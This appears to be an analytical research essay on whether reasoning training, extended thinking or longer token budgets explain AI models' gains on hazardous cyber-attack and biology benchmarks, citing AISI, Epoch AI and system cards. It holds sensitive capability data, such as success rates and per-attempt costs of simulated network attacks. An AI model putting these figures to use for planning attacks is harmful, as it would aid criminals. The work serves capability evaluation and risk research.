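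Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most obvious candidate for a jump caused by larger pretraining. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was already a reasoning model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

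The Firefox result makes the improvement look broader than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so a model that could exploit those two could succeed repeatedly. But Mythos Preview was still well ahead of Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed those bugs. It could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably.

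AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on its 32-step simulated corporate network, giving each 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, a gap of three successes to none would still occur by chance about one time in five. Because the budgets were equal, the difference must come from an improvement in the model itself rather than a larger token allowance.

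Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trained the model. It mentions web data, private data, text generated by other models and "substantial post-training", but gives no figures for size or compute. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, which it keeps secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those advances concerned pretraining or reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, special hacking practice doesn't explain the skill, but either stage of training could have improved all three of those abilities.

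Claims about Mythos's size are inferences. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates from Anthropic's total computing power that it trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ operations. He expects that larger or better pretraining drove much of the improvement. The article also cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, but adds that 10²⁷ operations is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts.

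A later statement from Anthropic fits this estimate without confirming it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic said its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the Mythos models could have used more. If Greenblatt's guess is right, Mythos Preview combines pretraining on the scale of GPT-4.5's, or larger, with the reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked. Its results would then suggest that scale improves hacking ability much more when a model can also reason and act over long runs.

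Anthropic released the next Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5, and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of training improves performance on hazardous tasks.

The type of skill that improved is a weak clue to the cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and finds a clear advance in developing exploits, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It finds no clear evidence of a similar leap in discovering flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after the model's release, but they were also spending far more to find them. On curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Exploit development requires a long chain of correct steps, which is where GPT-4.5 was weakest,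 so the advance seems to come more from better reasoning and acting than from wider knowledge. However, earlier models were already good at finding flaws and may have left less room for improvement.

Stronger evidence comes from two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April. In AISI's first evaluation, the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. Anthropic was using an early version internally by 24 February and changed the training several times before the final version. It doesn't say which stage of training it changed, but six weeks is a short time to redo the pretraining of a very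 large model. The two versions therefore probably shared the same pretraining, in which case the difference between them came from post-training.

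## The same model with thinking on and off

GPT-4.5 differed from OpenAI's reasoning models in more than reasoning training. A cleaner comparison is to run the same model with thinking off and then on, which hybrid models allow. Testers have done this with a few models on hazardous tasks, and the gains are much less consistent than in mathematics.

### The two-by-two design

To separate training from inference completely, a researcher would need four scores:

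| | Short inference | Long inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | A | B |
| After reasoning training | C | D |

The training effect is C − A, the gain from reasoning training when inference stays short. The inference effect is B − A, the gain the untrained model gets from writing more. The interaction is (D − C) − (B − A), the trained model's gain from writing more minus the untrained model's gain. The three add up to the total improvement, D − A.

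Suppose A is 20%, B is 24%, C is 26% and D is 54%. The training effect is 6 points, the inference effect is 4 and the interaction is 24. Most of the 34-point improvement then requires both the training and the extra tokens, because the training helps mainly by making the model better at using those tokens.

Running a hybrid model with thinking off and then on gives C and D. The gap between them, 28 points in the example, combines the inference effect with the interaction. It leaves out the training effect, because turning thinking off doesn't undo the training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains that in that model a system prompt, text placed ahead of the user's message, sets the maximum number of thinking tokens. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same in both modes. A small gap could therefore mean that reasoning training did little, or that it improved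 both modes equally.

B is the hardest score to obtain. Developers rarely release the exact model they began reasoning training with, and a model that has never learned to use a long chain of thought may stop early or repeat itself. Giving the base model hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did, is another way to let it use more tokens, but it requires a way to pick out the right answer. Most published analyses therefore use only A, C and D.

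### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The most closely studied case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Analysts take the score before reasoning training from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord plotted both models' scores against the average number of tokens they wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets fell close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points. The older model fell slightly below the line. Because that gap is measured at equal length, Ord attributed it to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer inference.

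| Test | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer inference | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The line must eventually bend, because no score can exceed 100%. On the mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero, an S-shaped curve is probably more accurate and would make the split less extreme. But Ord finds that the training gain remains substantially smaller whichever S-shaped curve he fits.

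Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had studied the same pair earlier and found a much more even split. They used a measure called compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced it. They first fit an S-shaped curve f that predicts a model family's score from its training compute. If a reasoning model scores S, and its counterpart without reasoning training used compute C, the gain is

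CEG = f⁻¹(S) / C

A gain of 10 means the older model would have needed ten times as much pretraining to match the new one. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. For the Claude pair, the central estimate was around 10, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on to estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from extended thinking. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

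The two analyses disagree partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even with thinking off, wrote answers two to three times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI attributes all of the model's gains in this mode to training, while Ord attributes the gains from the extra length to inference.

On MATH level 5, a chain of thought up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 5.7 points per doubling. At that rate, if the thinking-off model writes twice as much as the older model, about 5.7 points should be credited to training instead of inference. If it writes three times as much, about 9 points should be. Training's share then rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is most of the way to an even split. The rest of the difference probably comes from the units, because a point near the top of the S-shaped curve takes more compute to gain than a point in the middle.

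Both ways of counting are valid. If reasoning training taught the model to check its work, and checking takes more words, the benefit requires both. The claim that reasoning training *together with* extended inference caused the recent jumps doesn't depend on how much each contributed. The split matters more for cost, because a developer pays for training once, but, as Ord points out, someone pays for longer inference every time the model is used.

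Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI considers this plausible because Anthropic describes the newer model, without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of the older one. But the assumption can't be exactly right, because Anthropic says the newer model's training data included public web pages from as late as November 2024, after the older model's release. Ord argues that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better model, his conclusion would only be stronger, since part of the small training gain would have come from something else. That would weaken the common-cause claim, however, because reasoning training would deserve less of the credit.

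### Do harder tasks simply need more tokens?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against counting every increase in tokens as inference scaling. Redwood, an AI safety research group, points out that models now complete longer tasks, which take more work whether a person or a model does them. It proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of the cost of having a person do the same task.

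Suppose a ten-hour task costs $500 when a person does it and $5 when a model does. A newer model then completes a hundred-hour task for $50. It uses ten times as much computing power, but it still costs 1% as much as a person, so Redwood wouldn't count this as inference scaling. If the newer model had instead needed $150 for the original ten-hour task, its cost would have risen to 30% of the human cost. Gains that come from raising this percentage have to stop once AI costs as much as people do.

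The objection doesn't undermine Ord's split for the Claude pair. A MATH problem takes a person the same time whichever mode the model runs in, so a chain of thought 30 times as long raises the model's cost relative to a human's. The objection applies to generalizing from this one pair of models to AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at the same share of human cost. Its post illustrates the argument with invented data, so this is still a hypothesis. A commenter on the post suggests an easy way to test it, by checking whether inference costs have doubled faster than time horizons.

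Redwood's distinction matters for hazardous tasks because they vary widely in length. A 32-step network attack needs more tokens than a multiple-choice question about virology, even if the model is equally efficient at both.

### The same Claude pair on hazardous tasks

The pair that gained 24 to 49 points in mathematics and science gained very little on Anthropic's own hazard tests.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
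|---|---|---|
| Easy hacking challenges | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Medium hacking challenges | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Cybench, solved at least once | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Virology with images, pick all true statements | above the human baseline | about the same |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions, better than experts | similar | 17 of 33 |

The newer model solved four more of the 36 easy and medium hacking challenges than the older one. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in three.

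The hacking tests were poorly suited to detecting an improvement in reliability because Anthropic gave the models 5 to 30 attempts at each of its own challenges. Anthropic also prompted for chain-of-thought reasoning and reflection in these tests, so the older model may have done some of the same thinking without special training. Anthropic doesn't specify which thinking mode produced the newer model's hacking scores.

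Those explanations work less well for biology, where Anthropic used extended thinking in all its tests. The virology result supports SecureBio's view that AI's lead over virologists did not come from reasoning models. It also conflicts somewhat with the results for OpenAI's models, since o1 clearly beat GPT-4o on an easier version of the virology test. OpenAI may have changed more between those two models, including how they handle images, than Anthropic did between its own.

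### Results with thinking off and on

Two studies tested models both ways on hazardous tasks and published enough detail to compare.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source software projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Software then checks that the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The comparison of thinking on and off used 300 randomly chosen flaws and allowed 100 steps per task in both settings.

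Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports hacking and biology tests of three hybrid models, each run with thinking on and off. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The hacking tests were Cybench, with one run of at most 30 messages per challenge, and PACEBench, a set of simulated attacks in which each model had five attempts of up to 150 steps. The biology tests were BioLP-Bench, the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and the biology part of WMDP.

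| Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5 | 7.7% (minimal effort) | 22.0% (high effort) |
| Cybench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| PACEBench (weighted score) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0 | 10.0 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 73.2% |
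| | Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 63.0% |
| BioLP-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| WMDP, biology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 82.9% | 83.4% |

### Hacking

GPT-5's result on CyberGym is the strongest evidence that extended thinking can cause a large jump on a hazardous task. It reproduced about 66 of the 300 flaws at high effort and 23 at minimal effort, a difference far too big to be chance. Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference, because memorised answers should help in both settings and, at minimal effort, GPT-5 did equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended.

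The result also suggests a strong interaction between reasoning training and thinking at length. On the full set of flaws, GPT-5 at minimal effort scored about 8%, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from four months earlier without reasoning training, scored about 9%. If GPT-4.1 is a fair stand-in for a model before reasoning training, the training had almost no effect on its own, and nearly all the benefit appeared only when the model could think at length. That assumption is very uncertain, because the two models differ in other ways and minimal effort may make GPT-5 give up too soon. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of problem in o4-mini, which scored only about 2.5% because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

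The other three models in the comparison, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only modestly from thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on the full set with thinking off, more than twice GPT-5's score at minimal effort, but GPT-5 scored higher when both models used thinking. GPT-5's score nearly tripled with extended thinking, so testing only GPT-5 or only Claude would give a misleading estimate of how much thinking improves hacking ability.

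Shanghai AI Lab's results vary in the same way. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B went from two Cybench challenges to seven, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from eight to nine. With only 40 challenges and one run each, even Qwen3-32B's gain would appear by chance about 15% of the time. On PACEBench, Claude's score didn't change. No model in either mode completed that test's full attack chain, in which breaking into one machine reveals how to reach the next. The comparison therefore can't show whether thinking helps with the longest attacks.

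The lab concludes that enhanced reasoning directly raises the risk of cyber attacks. That fits the Qwen models better than it fits Claude.

The most likely reason for the small Claude gains is that an agent can still reason in writing when extended thinking is off. It can write a sentence or two about its plan before each command, read the result, and adjust. Over dozens of steps, this adds up to a long chain of thought, and the agent has tested many of the ideas in it on a real computer. Extended thinking adds more reasoning before each step, but the agent may already have most of the reasoning it needs.

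Shanghai AI Lab's results on ordinary tests are consistent with this. Turning thinking on raised the three models' scores by 30, 37 and 43 points on AIME 2024, where the model has to answer in one go, and by 24 to 35 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. It helped little or not at all on GAIA, where an agent uses tools to answer questions that take several steps. Claude gained 4 points, Qwen3-8B gained less than 1, and Qwen3-32B lost 8.

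GPT-5 may be an exception because of where it reasons. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think in a separate chain of thought before they respond, so minimal effort may remove most of their planning. Claude, with thinking off, may do more of its planning in its visible output. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A tester could do so by counting all the tokens in each run, including the comments between commands, and comparing the models at equal totals, as Ord did for mathematics.

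### Biology

Thinking helped most on ProtocolQA. All three models improved by 10 to 23 points, and the two Qwen models' gains are too large to be easily explained by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain, from 68 to 79 correct answers out of 108, would be weaker evidence on its own, but Anthropic independently found the same thing. It tested the model at several thinking lengths on four sets of laboratory questions, covering protocols, figures, DNA and protein sequences, and cloning. Longer thinking improved the score only on ProtocolQA.

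The multiple-choice format probably explains some of this. Each question lists several possible changes to a procedure, and a model with time to think can check every one against the text. On BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the error without a list, thinking added only 2 to 4 points. The gain is probably real, because all three models improved and the test has 800 cases, but it is much smaller than the 13-to-16-point gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models on the same test.

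On WMDP, the nearly saturated recall test, thinking made almost no difference. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out. Expert graders for Anthropic likewise noticed that thinking often didn't seem to improve answers to the 33 bioweapons knowledge questions.

These results fit fairly well with the rule that thinking helps more when the question contains the information needed to check an answer than when the answer depends on outside knowledge. Epoch AI found a related pattern across a wide range of ordinary tests. Reasoning models improved on about 90% of them, usually by more than 5 points, but barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that gains are larger where answers are easy to verify, which should make them larger for hacking than for laboratory troubleshooting. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more on ProtocolQA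 than on either hacking test, perhaps because extra thinking was largely redundant once it could try things out.

Shanghai AI Lab limited models without reasoning to 4,096 tokens per answer but set no limit for reasoning models, which could have affected the biology scores. The limit probably had little effect on multiple-choice questions, since few answers would need that many tokens, but it may have cut off some longer answers.

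Refusals are a bigger concern, because turning thinking on changes the refusal rate too. On 600 prompts about biological hazards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 68% with thinking off and 96% with thinking on, while Qwen3-32B's refusals fell from 32% to 19%. ProtocolQA's laboratory questions look less alarming than those prompts, so refusals probably don't explain the gains on it. But on a test with more alarming questions, thinking could make Claude look less capable and Qwen more capable without changing either model's knowledge.

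### Pairs that change more than thinking

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 look like an ideal pair, since they share a base model. Shanghai AI Lab tested the March 2025 version of V3 and the May 2025 version of R1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| PACEBench (weighted score) | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 48.1% | 76.9% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11.4% | 20.9% |
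| WMDP, biology | 84.4% | 86.3% |

(In its written conclusions, the lab swaps the two Cybench results and gives the lower one as 7.5%.)

R1 did better on everything, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. R1 always thinks at length, so it differs from V3 in both training and inference, and nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed. V3 had also already absorbed some reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly trained V3 to imitate an earlier version of R1, built on an older model called V2.5, so the gap between V3 and R1 leaves out whatever V3 learned from that imitation. On the other hand, DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples as well as with reinforcement learning, and the two versions that the lab tested came out two months apart with other improvements. These differences could make the effect of reasoning training look bigger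 than it is.

Alibaba built the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the same foundation as Qwen2.5-32B, but comparing the two has some of the same problems. QwQ-32B solved 10% of Cybench, compared with 2.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, and scored 21.6% on BioLP-Bench, compared with 8.0%. The rise on BioLP-Bench is about four times the biggest gain from turning thinking on. One possible explanation is that reasoning training improves troubleshooting even when thinking is off, an effect that on/off tests miss. But Qwen2.5-32B's BioLP-Bench score was oddly low, below the 8.9% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the rise may come from QwQ-32B following the test's instructions better.

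Comparing GPT-5 with and without thinking can mislead in a different way, because ChatGPT presents two separate models as one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes them as gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, with software that chooses between them. Comparing them is therefore more like comparing GPT-4o with o3 than like turning thinking on and off in one model. On SimpleQA's factual questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 55% and gpt-5-main 46%, but there is no way to tell whether the thinking helped or the models know different things. CyberGym's comparison avoids this problem if Wang and colleagues used the thinking model at both settings, which seems likely because that is the model OpenAI offers to developers.

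OpenAI ran only reasoning models on its own cyber ranges, so they don't provide an on/off comparison. But one result suggests that run length can matter more than model size. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it became the first model to complete the simulated online retailer, which o3 had failed to complete. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the smaller model typically ran for longer.

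### When "off" stops meaning off

By 2026, turning thinking off had become an even less reliable sign of how much a model was reasoning. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic ran all the tests in the chapter's benchmark section with "no thinking". Mythos Preview still solved all 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic used, on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%. In Shanghai AI Lab's test a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 20% with thinking off.

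The two tests aren't directly comparable because the Shanghai lab allowed only 30 messages per challenge. Even so, the improvement is large enough to show that turning on extended thinking wasn't necessary for it. Better training, including reasoning training, could have improved the models even with thinking off, as could larger pretraining or a better scaffold.

But Anthropic also gave the models a "think" tool, which they could call between commands to reason about what to do next. An agent with this tool can still produce a long chain of thought when thinking is turned off. To measure what extended inference contributed, a tester would also have to remove the tool and limit what the model writes between commands, then restore each of these separately. The model would still have its reasoning training. Only Anthropic could supply the other half of the two-by-two design, by running the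 same tests on the model from before that training began.

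## Longer runs on attack tasks

Turning thinking on lets a model reason more before each step. A tester can also let the model take more steps by raising the limit on tokens, cost or turns (a turn is one command and the response to it). The model stays the same, so any gain comes from the longer run. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the model, so longer runs may not be an independent cause of the 2024–2025 jumps.

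### Runs of 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, covers tests by AISI and Irregular. Each organisation ran models from before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks, for much longer than testers usually allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular's was 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their history when the context window filled up.

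Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The full suite has just over 70 tasks, so that is probably about six, too few for the exact percentage to mean much.

The long runs were also cheap enough for many criminals to afford. In AISI's tests, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100.

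AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it thinks the ability to use a long run depends on the model, because models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts.

Larger token budgets can't explain the rise in scores on AISI's easier, apprentice-level challenges. AISI has given every model since GPT-3.5 Turbo the same limit of 2.5 million tokens on these tasks. Newer models may have used more of those tokens, or used them better, but either would be a change in the models.

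### What a tenfold budget buys

AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If T₀ is the starting budget and b is the gain per doubling, the score at budget T is

S(T) = S(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

The clearest example is AISI's *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One is the 32-step corporate network, and the other requires a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%.

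Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. That is an average of about 1.9 more steps each time the number of tokens doubled. The first 1.9 extra steps took 10 million more tokens, and the last took about 50 million. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average 22 steps. An attempt with 100 million tokens costs about $80, so a billion would cost about $800.

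Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so on this range, switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview helped about as much as running Opus 4.6 for ten times as long.

The straight line can't continue forever, since no model can complete more than 32 steps. Simple retrying wouldn't produce a straight line either, because if a model has the same chance of solving a task on every attempt, its success rate rises quickly at first and then flattens. A steady rise over a whole suite probably occurs because the tasks vary in how many tokens they need. If some need a hundred thousand tokens, others a million and others ten million, each larger budget lets the model solve another group.

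AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives some support to Redwood Research's suspicion that models use more tokens mainly because they now take on longer tasks. For each hacking and software task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens.

A low token limit is particularly misleading for long attacks. AISI has never seen a model finish the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token limit AISI uses for easier challenges, even a model capable of the whole attack would have a completion rate of zero.

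Shorter runs can be a cheaper way to succeed, however. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If failed attempts use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower limit and at least 117 million at the higher one. An attacker who doesn't care which target they breach would therefore do better with many short attempts, but one who has to break into a particular, difficult system may need long ones.

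### Better models or longer runs?

The range results come close to the two-by-two design that would separate a model's training from its inference:

| Model | Reasoning training | Steps with 10 million tokens | Steps with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 1.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 9.8 | about 16 |

The total improvement is about 14 steps. About 8 of them appear when both models have the same budget, and the other 6 appear only when Opus 4.6 runs for ten times as long. On this comparison, better models account for a little more than half of the gain.

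How to interpret the other 6 steps depends on the missing score. If GPT-4o would also have gained 6 steps from a longer run, extended inference would be a separate cause that helps any model. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, but its progress had apparently stalled before then. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's chart shows older models such as GPT-4o flattening out early, while the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. More tokens would probably have helped GPT-4o little, so most of the 6 steps required both a newer model and a longer run.

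This doesn't show that reasoning training made the difference. Opus 4.6 came out a year and a half after the version of GPT-4o in the study, and the two also differed in pretraining, training with tools and much else. GPT-4o was also the only one of the seven models without reasoning training.

Among the other six models, Folkerts and colleagues found that each generation did better than the last at a fixed budget. All six had reasoning training, so its presence alone can't explain these gains. On the industrial range, even the newest models completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps, so neither better models nor longer runs had helped much there by February 2026.

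McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied these differences between generations in more detail, using AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. Once models had started to solve tasks, the scores of later models rose more steeply almost without exception, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and slope.

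The oldest of the ten was o3, so every model in the comparison had reasoning training. Something else must have made the later models better at using long runs. More reinforcement learning on long tasks is a likely explanation, but better pretraining could have contributed, and so could training models to work from a condensed history, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. They estimated that the share of hacking tasks within reach was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. The newest model also solved the tasks within its reach more consistently. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could reach, it used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest.

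Newer models solved the easier tasks faster and kept making progress on the hard ones for longer, so their gains did not come from writing more on every task. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Token budgets also affect how far apart the models seem to be. AISI estimates that for frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. A tester who used a small token budget would underestimate the newest models most.

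### When more tokens don't help

If longer runs helped with everything, they might explain the gains in biology as well as hacking. To test this, McFadyen and colleagues gave six reasoning models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 onwards, very large budgets on five tests outside cyber security. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and the researchers counted only the best one.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
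|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

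The gains on the two software tests are small partly because testers already allow a lot of tokens on them, so most of the benefit comes below the usual limit. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, yet a limit more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an exploit. A hacking agent usually finds out quickly whether a command has worked, while a model that gives medical advice can't find out whether the patient got better.

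An experiment on feedback supports this explanation. In half the attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, submitting further answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the models could run code, feedback did not significantly affect whether they eventually succeeded.

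Without feedback, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the last answer instead of the best therefore lowered the results, most of all on HealthBench, where the models often produced better answers but couldn't identify them. When the researchers split the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the HealthBench success rate rose from 50% to 78%. An answer was a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median.

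HealthBench scores may instead have stayed flat because the answers depend mostly on medical knowledge, which longer thinking can't supply, or because the small model that graded the answers was too unreliable to detect improvements. Testing models on the same medical questions with and without a way to check their answers would be more convincing.

None of the five tests measures hazardous biology, but laboratory troubleshooting poses the same problem as HealthBench, because the model can't repeat the experiment to see whether its fix works. Longer runs are therefore unlikely to be a common cause of the gains in hacking and biology.

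METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that long runs can bring limited gains even on tasks with good feedback. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, on tasks that were mostly software engineering. The model used its budget productively, but tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

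METR found that a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which condenses a model's history, probably did worse than METR's usual scaffold. This makes it harder to attribute the model's large gain on OpenAI's hacking challenges to its use of compaction alone. However, the simple scaffold had received much less development, and many of METR's tasks may have been too short to need compaction.

### Attack and defence

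Even within cyber security, extra computing power doesn't help equally with every task. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared attack tasks from Cybench with BOTS v1, a set of 31 questions about two simulated incidents at a company. To answer these questions, the model had to search security logs and work out what an attacker had done. The researchers limited the cost of each attempt, usually to $2.10, and calculated what the scores would have been if they had stopped the same runs at $0.80.

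| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that models attack better with a larger budget, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. They think extra money lets an attacking model explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, it often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the important evidence.

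The table only partly supports this. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence because it had already scored 91%. The incident questions are also old and public, and a larger budget can't improve answers that a model memorised in training. With no tools and no access to the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, probably in part because their training data included the answers.

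DeepSeek v4 Flash provides better evidence because it had much more room to improve. Kassianik and colleagues reran it on the defensive questions with a $4.20 limit, and its score rose by only 0.9 points (plausible range: −4.9 to +6.9). However, a separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 runs, so this may not have been a fair test of the larger budget. The difference between attack and defence seems plausible, but three models and one set of old incidents aren't enough to establish it.

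### Could an older model have used the extra room?

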